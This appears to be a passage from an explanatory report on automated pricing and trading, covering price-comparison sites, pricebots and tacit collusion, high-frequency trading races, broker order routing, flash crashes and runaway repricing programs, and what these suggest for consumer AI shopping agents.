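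Shoppers who clicked on the bargain saw a page promoting upgrades. The retailer sold the low-quality version of the common module at a slight loss, but its markups were 17% on the medium-quality version and 27% on the high-quality one. The low-quality module brought in customers for the better ones. When a website dropped from first to seventh on the low-quality list, its sales of high-quality modules halved, although their price had not changed.

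In the simple hidden-fee model, sellers give back everything they earn on extras by cutting the advertised price. Ellison and Ellison explain that the Pricewatch sellers kept some of it because a lower price attracts mainly the thriftiest shoppers, who are the least likely to upgrade. When one of the retailer's websites was first on a list for larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. First place therefore brought in many customers who earned the shop little, which weakened the incentive to undercut. For the common module, the elasticity of demand alone implied a markup of 4.2%. Allowing for this effect raised it to 8.3%, close to the 7.7% the retailer earned.

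As in the gatekeeper model, a comparison site that earns its revenue from sellers' fees has to leave sellers some profit. Ellison and Ellison call this problem the "search engine revenue paradox" in *Supplement to "Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet"* (2009).

The study does not show that shoppers would have been better off without Pricewatch, because it has no comparison group of people who bought memory without it. The sums were also small. In the two categories of smaller modules, average markups of about 8% and 12% came to roughly $5 and $10. Sellers recovered part of what easy comparison had cost them, but they also made shoppers contend with poor products and spend time reading small print, which benefited no one. The sales data come from one retailer in an unusual market, so the 12% is a weak guide to other products, though airlines and hotels use similar tactics.

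An AI agent could defeat many of these tactics. Ellison and Ellison observed that a shopper could not ask a search engine for a decent memory module with reasonable shipping, returns and warranty. A shopper can ask Muse or Dots for that, and they can also go through the checkout and untick the boxes. But software that reads shops' pages can be misled in ways that Pricewatch could not, because Pricewatch had shops enter their prices in a database. In 2001 Yahoo's shopping search gathered prices automatically from merchants' pages. When Ellison and Ellison searched it for a memory module, the five cheapest results came from merchants who had got the program to read their price as zero. A person could easily see the real prices, which were 50–100% above those on Pricewatch.

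### Where comparison lowered prices

The evidence from life insurance is more encouraging. Websites that compared term life policies, which pay a fixed sum if the holder dies within a set period, appeared in the mid-1990s. In a 2002 study of individual policies sold between 1992 and 1997, the economists Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee found that prices fell faster for groups of people who were taking up the internet faster, but only after the comparison sites had opened. Prices of whole life insurance, which the sites did not cover, did not follow this pattern. This makes it less likely that internet users were getting cheaper insurance for some other reason.

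Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the internet had reduced term life insurance prices by 8–15%, and that consumers gained at least $115 million a year. Prices for similar policies spread further apart when few people used comparison sites, then moved closer together as use grew. *The impact of shopbot use on prices and price dispersion* combines online book prices with records of people's browsing from August 1999 onwards, and links greater shopbot use to lower prices.

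The difference from Pricewatch probably lies in the product. Term life cover is much the same from any sound insurer, and a book is the same wherever it is sold. Sellers of memory modules could change the quality, warranty, delivery and return policy, and the ranking took no account of most of these. Timing may also matter, because the insurance data end in 1997, within about two years of the first comparison sites, so insurers had little time to adapt. By 2000 Pricewatch's sellers had adapted to the site several times. Access to prices helped consumers in both markets, but sellers on Pricewatch changed what was being compared.

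Agents that can read terms would make comparison work for more products the way it did for life insurance. How many more is uncertain, because these studies observed people who compared prices with software and then decided for themselves. The sellers in those studies did not face buyers that could check every clause or make a counter-offer.

### Price wars in simulation

Sellers can also use software to respond to each other's prices. In the late 1990s, the bookseller Books.com looked up a title at Amazon, Borders and Barnes & Noble whenever a customer showed interest in it, then undercut the lowest of the three prices, typically by 1% of the retail price. Greenwald and Kephart called such programs "pricebots" and simulated what would happen if every seller had one.

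Their main setup, converted to the coffee machine's units, has five shops selling a machine that costs them 60 and is worth 100 to every buyer. Three-quarters of buyers use a shopbot and go to the cheapest shop, while the rest pick a shop at random. If everyone used a shopbot, competition would push the price to 60, and if no one did, every shop would charge 100.

With a mixture of buyers, no set of prices is stable. If each shop picks whatever price earns it the most until a rival moves, the shops undercut one another in small steps until the price reaches 62.50. At that price, the cheapest shop sells to 80% of buyers at a profit of 2.50 each. Another shop would earn as much by charging 100 and selling only to the 5% who choose it at random. Its profit would be 40 on each sale, and 5% of 40 equals 80% of 2.50. It therefore raises its price to 100, the others follow, and the price war begins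 again.

Greenwald and Kephart also tried two other kinds of pricebot. One draws its price at random from the range that game theory recommends. The other ignores its rivals, keeps moving its price in the same direction while profit rises, and turns back when profit falls. Their profit figures imply these average prices:

| How the five shops set prices | Average price paid |
|---|---|
| Random draws recommended by game theory | 70 |
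| Best response to rivals' current prices | 81 |
| Trial and error, ignoring rivals | 94 |

Buyers did worst against the simplest pricebots, which set prices by trial and error. The cheapest shop charged nearly as much as a monopolist would, even though three-quarters of buyers used shopbots that worked perfectly. When two of these pricebots keep undercutting each other, they take turns being the cheapest, so neither gains customers over time, and both learn that higher prices bring higher profits. The result is tacit collusion, in which sellers reach a price above the competitive level without communicating.

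Greenwald and Kephart then let one of the undercutting pricebots change its price five times as often as the others. It earned about three times as much as each rival. The sellers' combined profit barely changed, so its extra profit came from the slower sellers, and buyers paid about the same. Every seller would want to be faster, but if all sped up equally, none would gain. Greenwald and Kephart predicted "a sort of arms race" in which sellers would bombard shopbots with requests for rivals' prices and shopbots would begin to charge for them.

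The simulated buyers bought at random moments, so they paid 100 or 63 depending on where the price was in its cycle. A consumer's agent that could wait would buy when the price was near its lowest, and if enough agents did that, the shops would find few buyers when the price was at its highest.

### Pricing software in real markets

Real retailers later came to differ in how quickly they changed prices, but this did not lead to endless price wars. The economists Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large US online retailers in 2018 and 2019. The fastest retailers could change prices within the hour, another changed them daily, and the slowest weekly. The slower the retailer, the more it charged for the same product, with the weekly ones charging roughly 30% more than the fastest.

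Brown and MacKay (2023) offer an explanation that requires no collusion. If a fast retailer's software automatically undercuts its rivals, a slow retailer gains little by cutting its price, because the fast one will be cheaper again within hours. The slow retailer does better by keeping its price high and serving customers who prefer it anyway. The fast one can then charge more too while staying slightly cheaper. In their model, calibrated to these retailers, average prices are about 5% higher than if all retailers set prices at the same time. The 30% gap is therefore mostly a difference between shops, which a consumer's agent could avoid by comparing them, but comparison would not avoid the 5% increase because it raises the cheapest price as well.

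Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the effect is larger when neighbouring sellers all automate. Pricing software became widely available there around 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in at least two of three ways: how often they changed prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to a rival. Stations that adopt software may already differ from others, for example in having better managers, so the economists used variation that came from decisions at brand headquarters rather than at the individual station.

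In the 2020 version of their paper, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by about 9% on average, but not for stations with no competitor in their area. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Better forecasting or lower costs can't easily explain this pattern, since they should help a lone station too. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The researchers could not inspect the programs and inferred adoption from prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

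German drivers already had something like a shopbot. Since 2013, petrol stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to the competition authority, which passes them on to price-comparison apps. The same data makes it easy for a station's software to track rivals' prices. Drivers can use an app to find the cheaper of two stations, but it is not much help when both have raised their prices.

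In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential details of their leases and received recommendations based on one another's data. That December the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost the average tenant in a building using it $70 a month. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more than others in booms but cut them more in downturns. They also found signs of coordination.

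RealPage denied wrongdoing and reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement bars the software from using rivals' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and allows models to be trained on such data only once the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor, but it pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing. In separate suits brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords and managers had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million in total.

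## High-frequency trading and what its speed race cost investors

Buying and selling are more fully automated in stock markets than in online shops. In the 1990s people on trading floors still handled most trades, but programs now do. Exchanges keep such exact records that economists can measure what these programs gain from one another. In the records they can see a race for speed called latency arbitrage, in which firms profit by reacting to public information a fraction of a second before others can change their quotes.

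### How an old quote costs every investor

Most exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share at stated prices. Someone who wants to trade at once accepts the best offer on the list. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. When several offers have the same price, the earliest one trades first, and the exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, even if they arrive a millionth of a second apart. Many offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread.

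Suppose a share is worth £10. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01, so it earns 1p on each share that ordinary investors trade with it. Then public news raises the share's value to £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now out of date, and the market maker's program sends a message to cancel it. At the same instant, nine other firms seeing the same news send orders to buy at £10.01. If all ten messages are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise, one of the nine firms buys 1,000 shares for 4p less than they are worth, and the market maker loses £40.

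The market maker loses an average of £36 each time such news arrives. If ordinary investors trade 3,600 shares between one piece of news and the next, quotes a full penny from £10 earn it £36 from them, and it breaks even. With quotes only half a penny from £10, it would earn £18 and lose about £40, so it has to use the wider spread. Investors who take no part in the race pay for it through that spread.

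The nine rivals win £4 each on average. A firm that became slightly faster than the rest would win £40 every time, so the others have to match it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this choice as a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the coffee-machine table. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains the race with a model in which firms invest in speed until they have spent the whole prize. This is more wasteful than the evenly matched contest described earlier, which used up half the prize.

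### Shorter opportunities, same profits

Budish and colleagues looked for these opportunities in two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of US shares. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in and around New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over an hour, but their movements over a thousandth of a second are almost unrelated because a change in one price takes time to reach the other. Before the second price adjusts, a fast firm can buy the cheaper investment and sell the other.

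The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. The median profit per opportunity stayed about the same, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility. Competition only raised the speed a firm needed to get the profit, whereas it normally reduces the profit itself.

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. Saving those 3 milliseconds had no obvious benefit for pension funds. Budish and colleagues estimated that the trade between the futures contract and the exchange-traded fund was alone worth about $75 million a year.

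### Counting the losers in London

Estimating the total is harder, because ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late to change the list of offers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages.

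The economists counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap depended on how quickly the exchange was working, but was never more than half a millisecond.

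Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed within half a millisecond of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

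Six firms won 82% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts. Other traders had posted 58% of the volume traded in races but took only about 20% of it, so much of the money moved from slower participants to a few fast ones. A cancellation came first in only a tenth of races. This happens to match the example, but partly for a different reason, since many of the old quotes belonged to firms too slow to compete.

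The average race was worth only about £2, so the sums are large only in total. The winner lost money in roughly one in five races because the price moved back. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other investors about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the value traded, which is 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid a spread of only slightly more than 3 basis points on these shares, so a market design that removed the reward for being first would cut the cost of trading by about 17%.

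The prize is worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion across the world's stock markets, extrapolating from nine weeks of data from one exchange. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about the cost when they plan their savings, although it matters to large investors. Some of those investors manage households' pensions, so households still bear part of the cost indirectly.

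These figures are more than ten years old, and by 2021 the fastest firms were competing over billionths of a second. But Aldridge's September 2026 survey still relies on the London study for direct measurements of the race.

### Automation also made trading cheaper

Traders' programs do much more than race, and the best evidence that they lowered costs comes from the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, specialists, the people who ran the market in each share, updated the best quoted prices by hand. The exchange automated these updates for a few shares at a time, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. Automatic updates gave trading programs faster feedback, and the programs became more active. Spreads narrowed for large companies' shares. The study found no significant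 effect for smaller companies' shares, possibly because it had too little data to detect one.

Investors received only part of the gain. The traders who supplied the quotes earned more per trade after the change, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to make them earn less. They attributed the increase to the time and money needed to build good programs, which meant the best ones had few rivals at first. They also warned that the two sides could end up in "an unproductive arms race".

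Much of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. This suggests that investors could have had most of the benefit of automation without the later spending on speed. However, a change in Canada showed that fast market makers were still useful in 2012. That April, Canadian regulators began basing their fees on the number of messages each trader sent. The increase fell mostly on high-frequency market makers, which update their quotes constantly. Trades, quotes and cancellations dropped by 30%.

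*Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012) reports that spreads then widened by 13% and that retail investors, meaning individuals trading for themselves, paid 9% more in spreads. A version dated November 2013, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, gives the widening as 9% and finds no change in what retail investors paid when they traded immediately. The evidence that the fee raised trading costs across the market is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt retail investors.

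The Canadian and London results are compatible. A market maker that can cancel quickly loses less to snipers and can offer a narrower spread. Canada's charge on every message made fast trading more expensive but did not remove the reward for arriving first. Such a charge penalizes a firm that keeps its quotes up to date more than a firm that sends an order only when it sees an old quote.

Andrei Kirilenko, then chief economist of the US futures regulator, and his co-authors found that small traders did worse in the main S&P 500 futures contract. According to IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows* (2012), 65 high-frequency firms made $23 million from other traders in October 2010. Most of it came from other short-term speculators, but small traders lost the most per contract. These small traders were in the same market as the fast firms,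 whereas most small orders for US shares go elsewhere.

In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from clearing orders in batches to trading continuously. Aldridge reports that liquidity improved for shares in small and medium-sized companies, but that faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. All these results describe ordinary trading, and investors can lose far more within minutes in a crash like that of 6 May 2010.

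### What the broker does with the order

When a small investor in the United States taps "buy", the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm such as Citadel Securities or Virtu that fills the order itself. The wholesaler has to match or beat the best price on the exchanges. It can often afford to beat that price because small investors seldom have information that is about to move the stock's price, so trading with them is safer than posting an offer that any sniper can take.

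Many wholesalers pay brokers for these orders. This payment for order flow helped Robinhood offer trading without commissions from 2015, and helped Schwab and other large brokers drop theirs in 2019. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the wholesaler that pays the broker most may not give the customer the best price. Brokers owe their customers best execution, and in 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized Robinhood partly for accepting high payments at the expense of its customers' prices. The European Union has since banned the practice, with a transition period for Germany that ran until 30 June 2026.

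To find out what customers really pay, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, became customers. They opened six accounts at five brokers and placed about 85,000 orders between December 2021 and June 2022. They bought the same share through several brokers at the same time, usually about $100 worth, and sold it about half an hour later. They also randomized which broker's order went first. Slides that Schwarz and colleagues (2024) presented at an investment conference give the averages:

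| Account | Cost of buying and selling, before commission | Improvement on the quoted price, cents per share | Payment to the broker, cents per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.07% | 7.8 | 0.10 |
| E*Trade | 0.20% | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Fidelity | 0.23% | 6.5 | None |
| Robinhood | 0.31% | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 0.44% | 3.6 | Not available |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 0.46% | 2.8 | None |

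Larger trades of up to $5,000 gave similar results. Buying and selling $5,000 of shares would cost about $3.60 through the cheapest account and $23 through the most expensive.

Payment for order flow does not explain the gap in prices between brokers. TD Ameritrade accepted payments and got its customers the best prices, while Interactive Brokers Pro accepted none, charged a commission and got its customers the worst. TD Ameritrade's customers got prices 3.4 cents a share better than Robinhood's customers did, but the payments to the two brokers differed by only about a tenth of a cent.

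Most of the gap arose because wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. The price difference between TD Ameritrade and Robinhood orders was as large when they went to the same wholesaler as when they went to different ones. Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence that wholesalers offer worse prices to brokers whose customers, as a group, are riskier to trade with. Those customers may, for example, be better informed or tend to buy the same shares at once. If so, a customer's price depends partly on who else uses the broker, and wholesalers can price discriminate without knowing anything about the individual customer.

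Customers had no practical way to discover any of this. Wholesalers published reports on the prices they gave, but these combined orders from all brokers and left out orders for fewer than 100 shares, which many small investors place.

Brokers could have got their customers better prices from the wholesalers they already used. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 150,000 trades, found that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker's customers, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. Simulated brokers that chose wholesalers by their past prices cut trading costs by 34%. Competition also helped, as existing wholesalers reduced their costs to customers by 14% after a new one entered.

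The savings that brokers advertise can also be misleading, because brokers measure them against the best quoted price. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow*, another randomized trial, found that orders sent directly to the market also beat that price. The official quote generally ignored offers for fewer than 100 shares, some of which were better, so an order could beat the quote without getting the best price available.

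The conflict of interest does more damage in share options, contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Ernst and Spatt (2022) found that payments to brokers are small for shares but large for options. In options, the market makers that paid brokers gave small investors worse prices, which cost those investors billions of dollars a year.

For a small investor, the choice of broker seems to matter far more than the speed race. The gap between the best and worst accounts was 39 basis points for buying and selling combined, or about 20 each way, compared with half a basis point for latency arbitrage. The comparison is rough, because the broker experiment included many thinly traded shares with wide spreads, while the London estimate gives most weight to heavily traded ones. Even a single basis point is worth $2.8 billion a year across the five brokers' customers, according to WashU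 Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers' pricing of stock trades* (2022).

### How far shopping resembles trading

The woman buying a coffee machine is in much the same position as a broker's customer, because someone else decides where her order goes. If the comparison holds, a slow agent is less of a danger to her than a provider that keeps using expensive sellers because nobody checks. Shops that can tell which agent is calling could also quote Muse's users and Dots' users different prices, based on what each group tends to accept.

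Meta's planned fee for businesses resembles payment for order flow. The evidence from shares and options suggests such a fee may do little harm if it is small compared with the differences in price between sellers. It becomes more dangerous when it is large, or when a provider can earn more by sending the customer to one seller than to another.

Speed matters much less in shopping. Most shops keep a price for hours or weeks and have more than one of each item in stock, so an agent that arrives a second late loses nothing. The exceptions are pricing mistakes and goods that run out, such as concert tickets. A shop can often cancel an order placed at a mistaken price, whereas a market maker usually has to honour the trade. Scarce goods are more like trading, because a ticket seller that serves whoever arrives first rewards the fastest agent, just as an exchange does. Aldridge points out that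 the new technical standards for shopping agents cover tools, payment and identity, but not who gets scarce goods. Sellers already compete on speed over hours and days, as the online pharmacies that undercut slower rivals did.

The small cost of the race in London is also a poor guide to what an arms race in shopping might cost. The spread on those shares was about 0.03% of the price, so there was little to compete for in each trade. The gain from selling the coffee machine was 40% of its value to the buyer, which gives the two sides far more to compete for.

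Goods also differ in ways that shares do not. Every ordinary share in a company is the same, and exchanges publish a best price throughout the day. Even with that benchmark, researchers needed tens of thousands of simultaneous trades to show how much brokers' prices differed. They could give several shopping agents the same request at the same moment, but the agents might return different products with different warranties and delivery dates, and someone would have to judge what those differences were worth. Unlike market makers, sellers of goods can also respond to comparison by making the product worse, as they did on Pricewatch.

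Finally, stock markets have common rules that protect even unskilled traders. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs made random bids and offers in an auction with many buyers and sellers. As long as the rules stopped them from trading at a loss, the programs achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Shoppers have no such common market, and each shop sets its own rules for agents. A consumer therefore depends more on her agent's skill and loyalty than an investor depends on a trading program's.

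## Flash crashes and runaway prices

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The fastest trading programs traded much as they did on other days.

### The crash in sequence

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, investigated the crash together. According to their report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the market was already under strain from Europe's debt crisis. By 2:30 pm New York time, standing offers to buy the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion that morning.

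At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, but they seldom hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had accumulated, and the E-mini fell 3%. There were few other buyers, so the fast traders began trading contracts back and forth with one another, a pattern the report compares to passing a hot potato. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about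 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those 14 seconds.

This trading also made the fund's program sell faster, because the program based its sales on trading volume. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the program would sell 9,000, even though nobody new wanted to own them.

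By 2:45:28 less than 1% of the morning's offers to buy remained. The exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

The worst disruption to many individual shares came later. Market makers had programmed their systems to pause after an abnormal price move so that staff could judge whether the prices were real and whether exchanges might later cancel their trades. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Many wholesalers also stopped filling most small investors' orders themselves and sent them to the exchanges, where buyers were disappearing.

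Some market makers had to keep offers to buy and sell posted at all times. They could do this with "stub quotes", offers so far from the market price that nobody expected them to trade, such as a penny to buy or $100,000 to sell. When the real offers ran out, orders to trade at the best available price were filled at the stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

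### Small investors with standing orders

Many of the worst trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders. These tell a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a set level, and the usual kind then sells at whatever price buyers are offering. Someone with a $40 share and a stop at $36 might expect to get about $36, but if the only remaining buyer offers $20, the order sells at $20. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next.

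Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, estimated in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010) that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in that half hour. If each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, an assumption she used for illustration, those investors would have lost over $200 million.

The exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price and let the rest stand. The owner of a $40 share who sold at $15 therefore got it back, while one who sold at $17 did not. An investor who had lost thousands of dollars through a stop-loss order told Marketplace (2010), a US radio programme, that the exchanges should have cancelled every trade from those minutes. Schapiro acknowledged to Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices without having their trades cancelled. But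 she said high-frequency traders had a "very profitable day", according to *SEC Chairman* (2011), a post by ICI, the US fund industry's trade association.

A stop-loss order is a very simple consumer-side agent. It sells automatically when the price falls to a level the investor chose in calmer conditions, even if the price fell only because there were no buyers for a few minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

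According to the official account, the crash began with the fund's program, and traders quickly questioned this. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that they suspected a different sale, of 3,000 contracts, by a seller the regulators never named. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it an unlikely cause. But economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

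In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with "spoofing" the E-mini, or placing large orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. They said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed remains in dispute.

The evidence on how the fall gathered pace is better. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before. It identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that the relationship between their holdings and prices did not change during the crash. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the five-second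 halt, while the fast traders sold.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The two findings are consistent because selling quickly does little harm until buyers become scarce, when it pushes the price down.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same signal that had once switched that code on.

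The old code split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the total. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count, without testing whether the rest still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling after the orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

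Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Managers saw the unwanted holdings grow, but no automatic control limited new orders based on those holdings. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there as well.

Knight's trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some investors paid too much and others got bargains. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty.

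### A $23 million book and goods for a penny

Two online booksellers caused a slower price runaway in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on fruit-fly development, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

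Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook, to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book, and that if a customer chose it for its better customer rating, it would buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

Each rule makes sense alone. If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath charges $99.83, and bordeebook then moves to $126.84. One full round multiplies the price by

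0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

a rise of about 27%. Eight rounds took bordeebook's price from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed it down to $134.97. At one round a day, the same rules would have brought the price back above $23 million in 51 days.

The price rises if the two factors multiply to more than 1 and falls if they multiply to less. Any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have sent the price up indefinitely. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's 0.17%, a $10 book would have fallen to a penny after about 2,030 rounds, which would take more than five years at one round a day but less than a day and a half at one a minute. A seller's program can prevent such a fall by setting a minimum price, and a maximum would have stopped the fly book's rise.

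Between 7 and 8 pm on 12 December 2014, sellers on Amazon's British site who used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to match competitors, found their goods listed for as little as a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for a* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that drove prices down, but Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the cause was still unclear days later. The cause may have been an ordinary software fault that reached every customer of the program at once.

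In this case, buyers gained at the sellers' expense. Go2Games, a video games retailer, had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for £146.59. Another seller said his entire stock had gone in under two hours. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of orders immediately, but it could not cancel those it had dispatched. Some sellers reported losing up to $30,000, according to Fortune.

Wrong data can have a similar effect even when the repricing software works as intended. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's seller forum, one seller says £6 items sold for 67p after Amazon's data feed added a nonexistent shipping charge, which the seller's repricing program deducted from the price. These are sellers' own accounts, but others in the thread describe the same problem at about the same time.

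### Conditions for a runaway

| | Fast feedback | Similar rules or shared software | Missing sanity check | Trades without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Within seconds | Many firms' systems paused after the same price moves | The fund's program ignored price | Yes |
| Knight Capital | None: the count that should have stopped the orders had failed | One firm's servers | Nothing compared orders sent with orders received | Yes |
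| *The Making of a Fly* | Once a day | Two different rules | No maximum price | No known sale |
| Penny listings | Disputed | Many sellers used one program | Penny prices went live | Many orders shipped |

The lack of a sanity check is the only factor that all four cases share. Feedback determines how far a price can move, and shared software determines how many people a fault affects. Losses depend mostly on whether anyone can trade before a person intervenes. The fly book, for example, reached the most absurd price of the four, but apparently nobody lost money on it.

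All this evidence comes from programs much simpler than Muse or Dots. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses three real failures or risks involving AI or investment funds, none of which is a runaway loop between AI agents. In its simulation of two trading agents, crowding into similar trades raises the risk that both suffer heavy losses together from 39.2% to 79.3%. The simulation uses invented data, so it illustrates how crowding could work but doesn't measure how likely it is. A stronger precedent, which the paper cites, is August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large funds spread losses to others whose only connection to them was similar holdings.

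In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) predicts that the danger from AI agents will depend less on their intelligence than on how varied they are, how tightly their actions are linked and how many rely on the same infrastructure. Gong has tested only a small part of the model behind this forecast. If the forecast is right, shopping is vulnerable, because millions of consumers already use agents from a few providers, and a single update to an AI model could change what they all buy on the same day.

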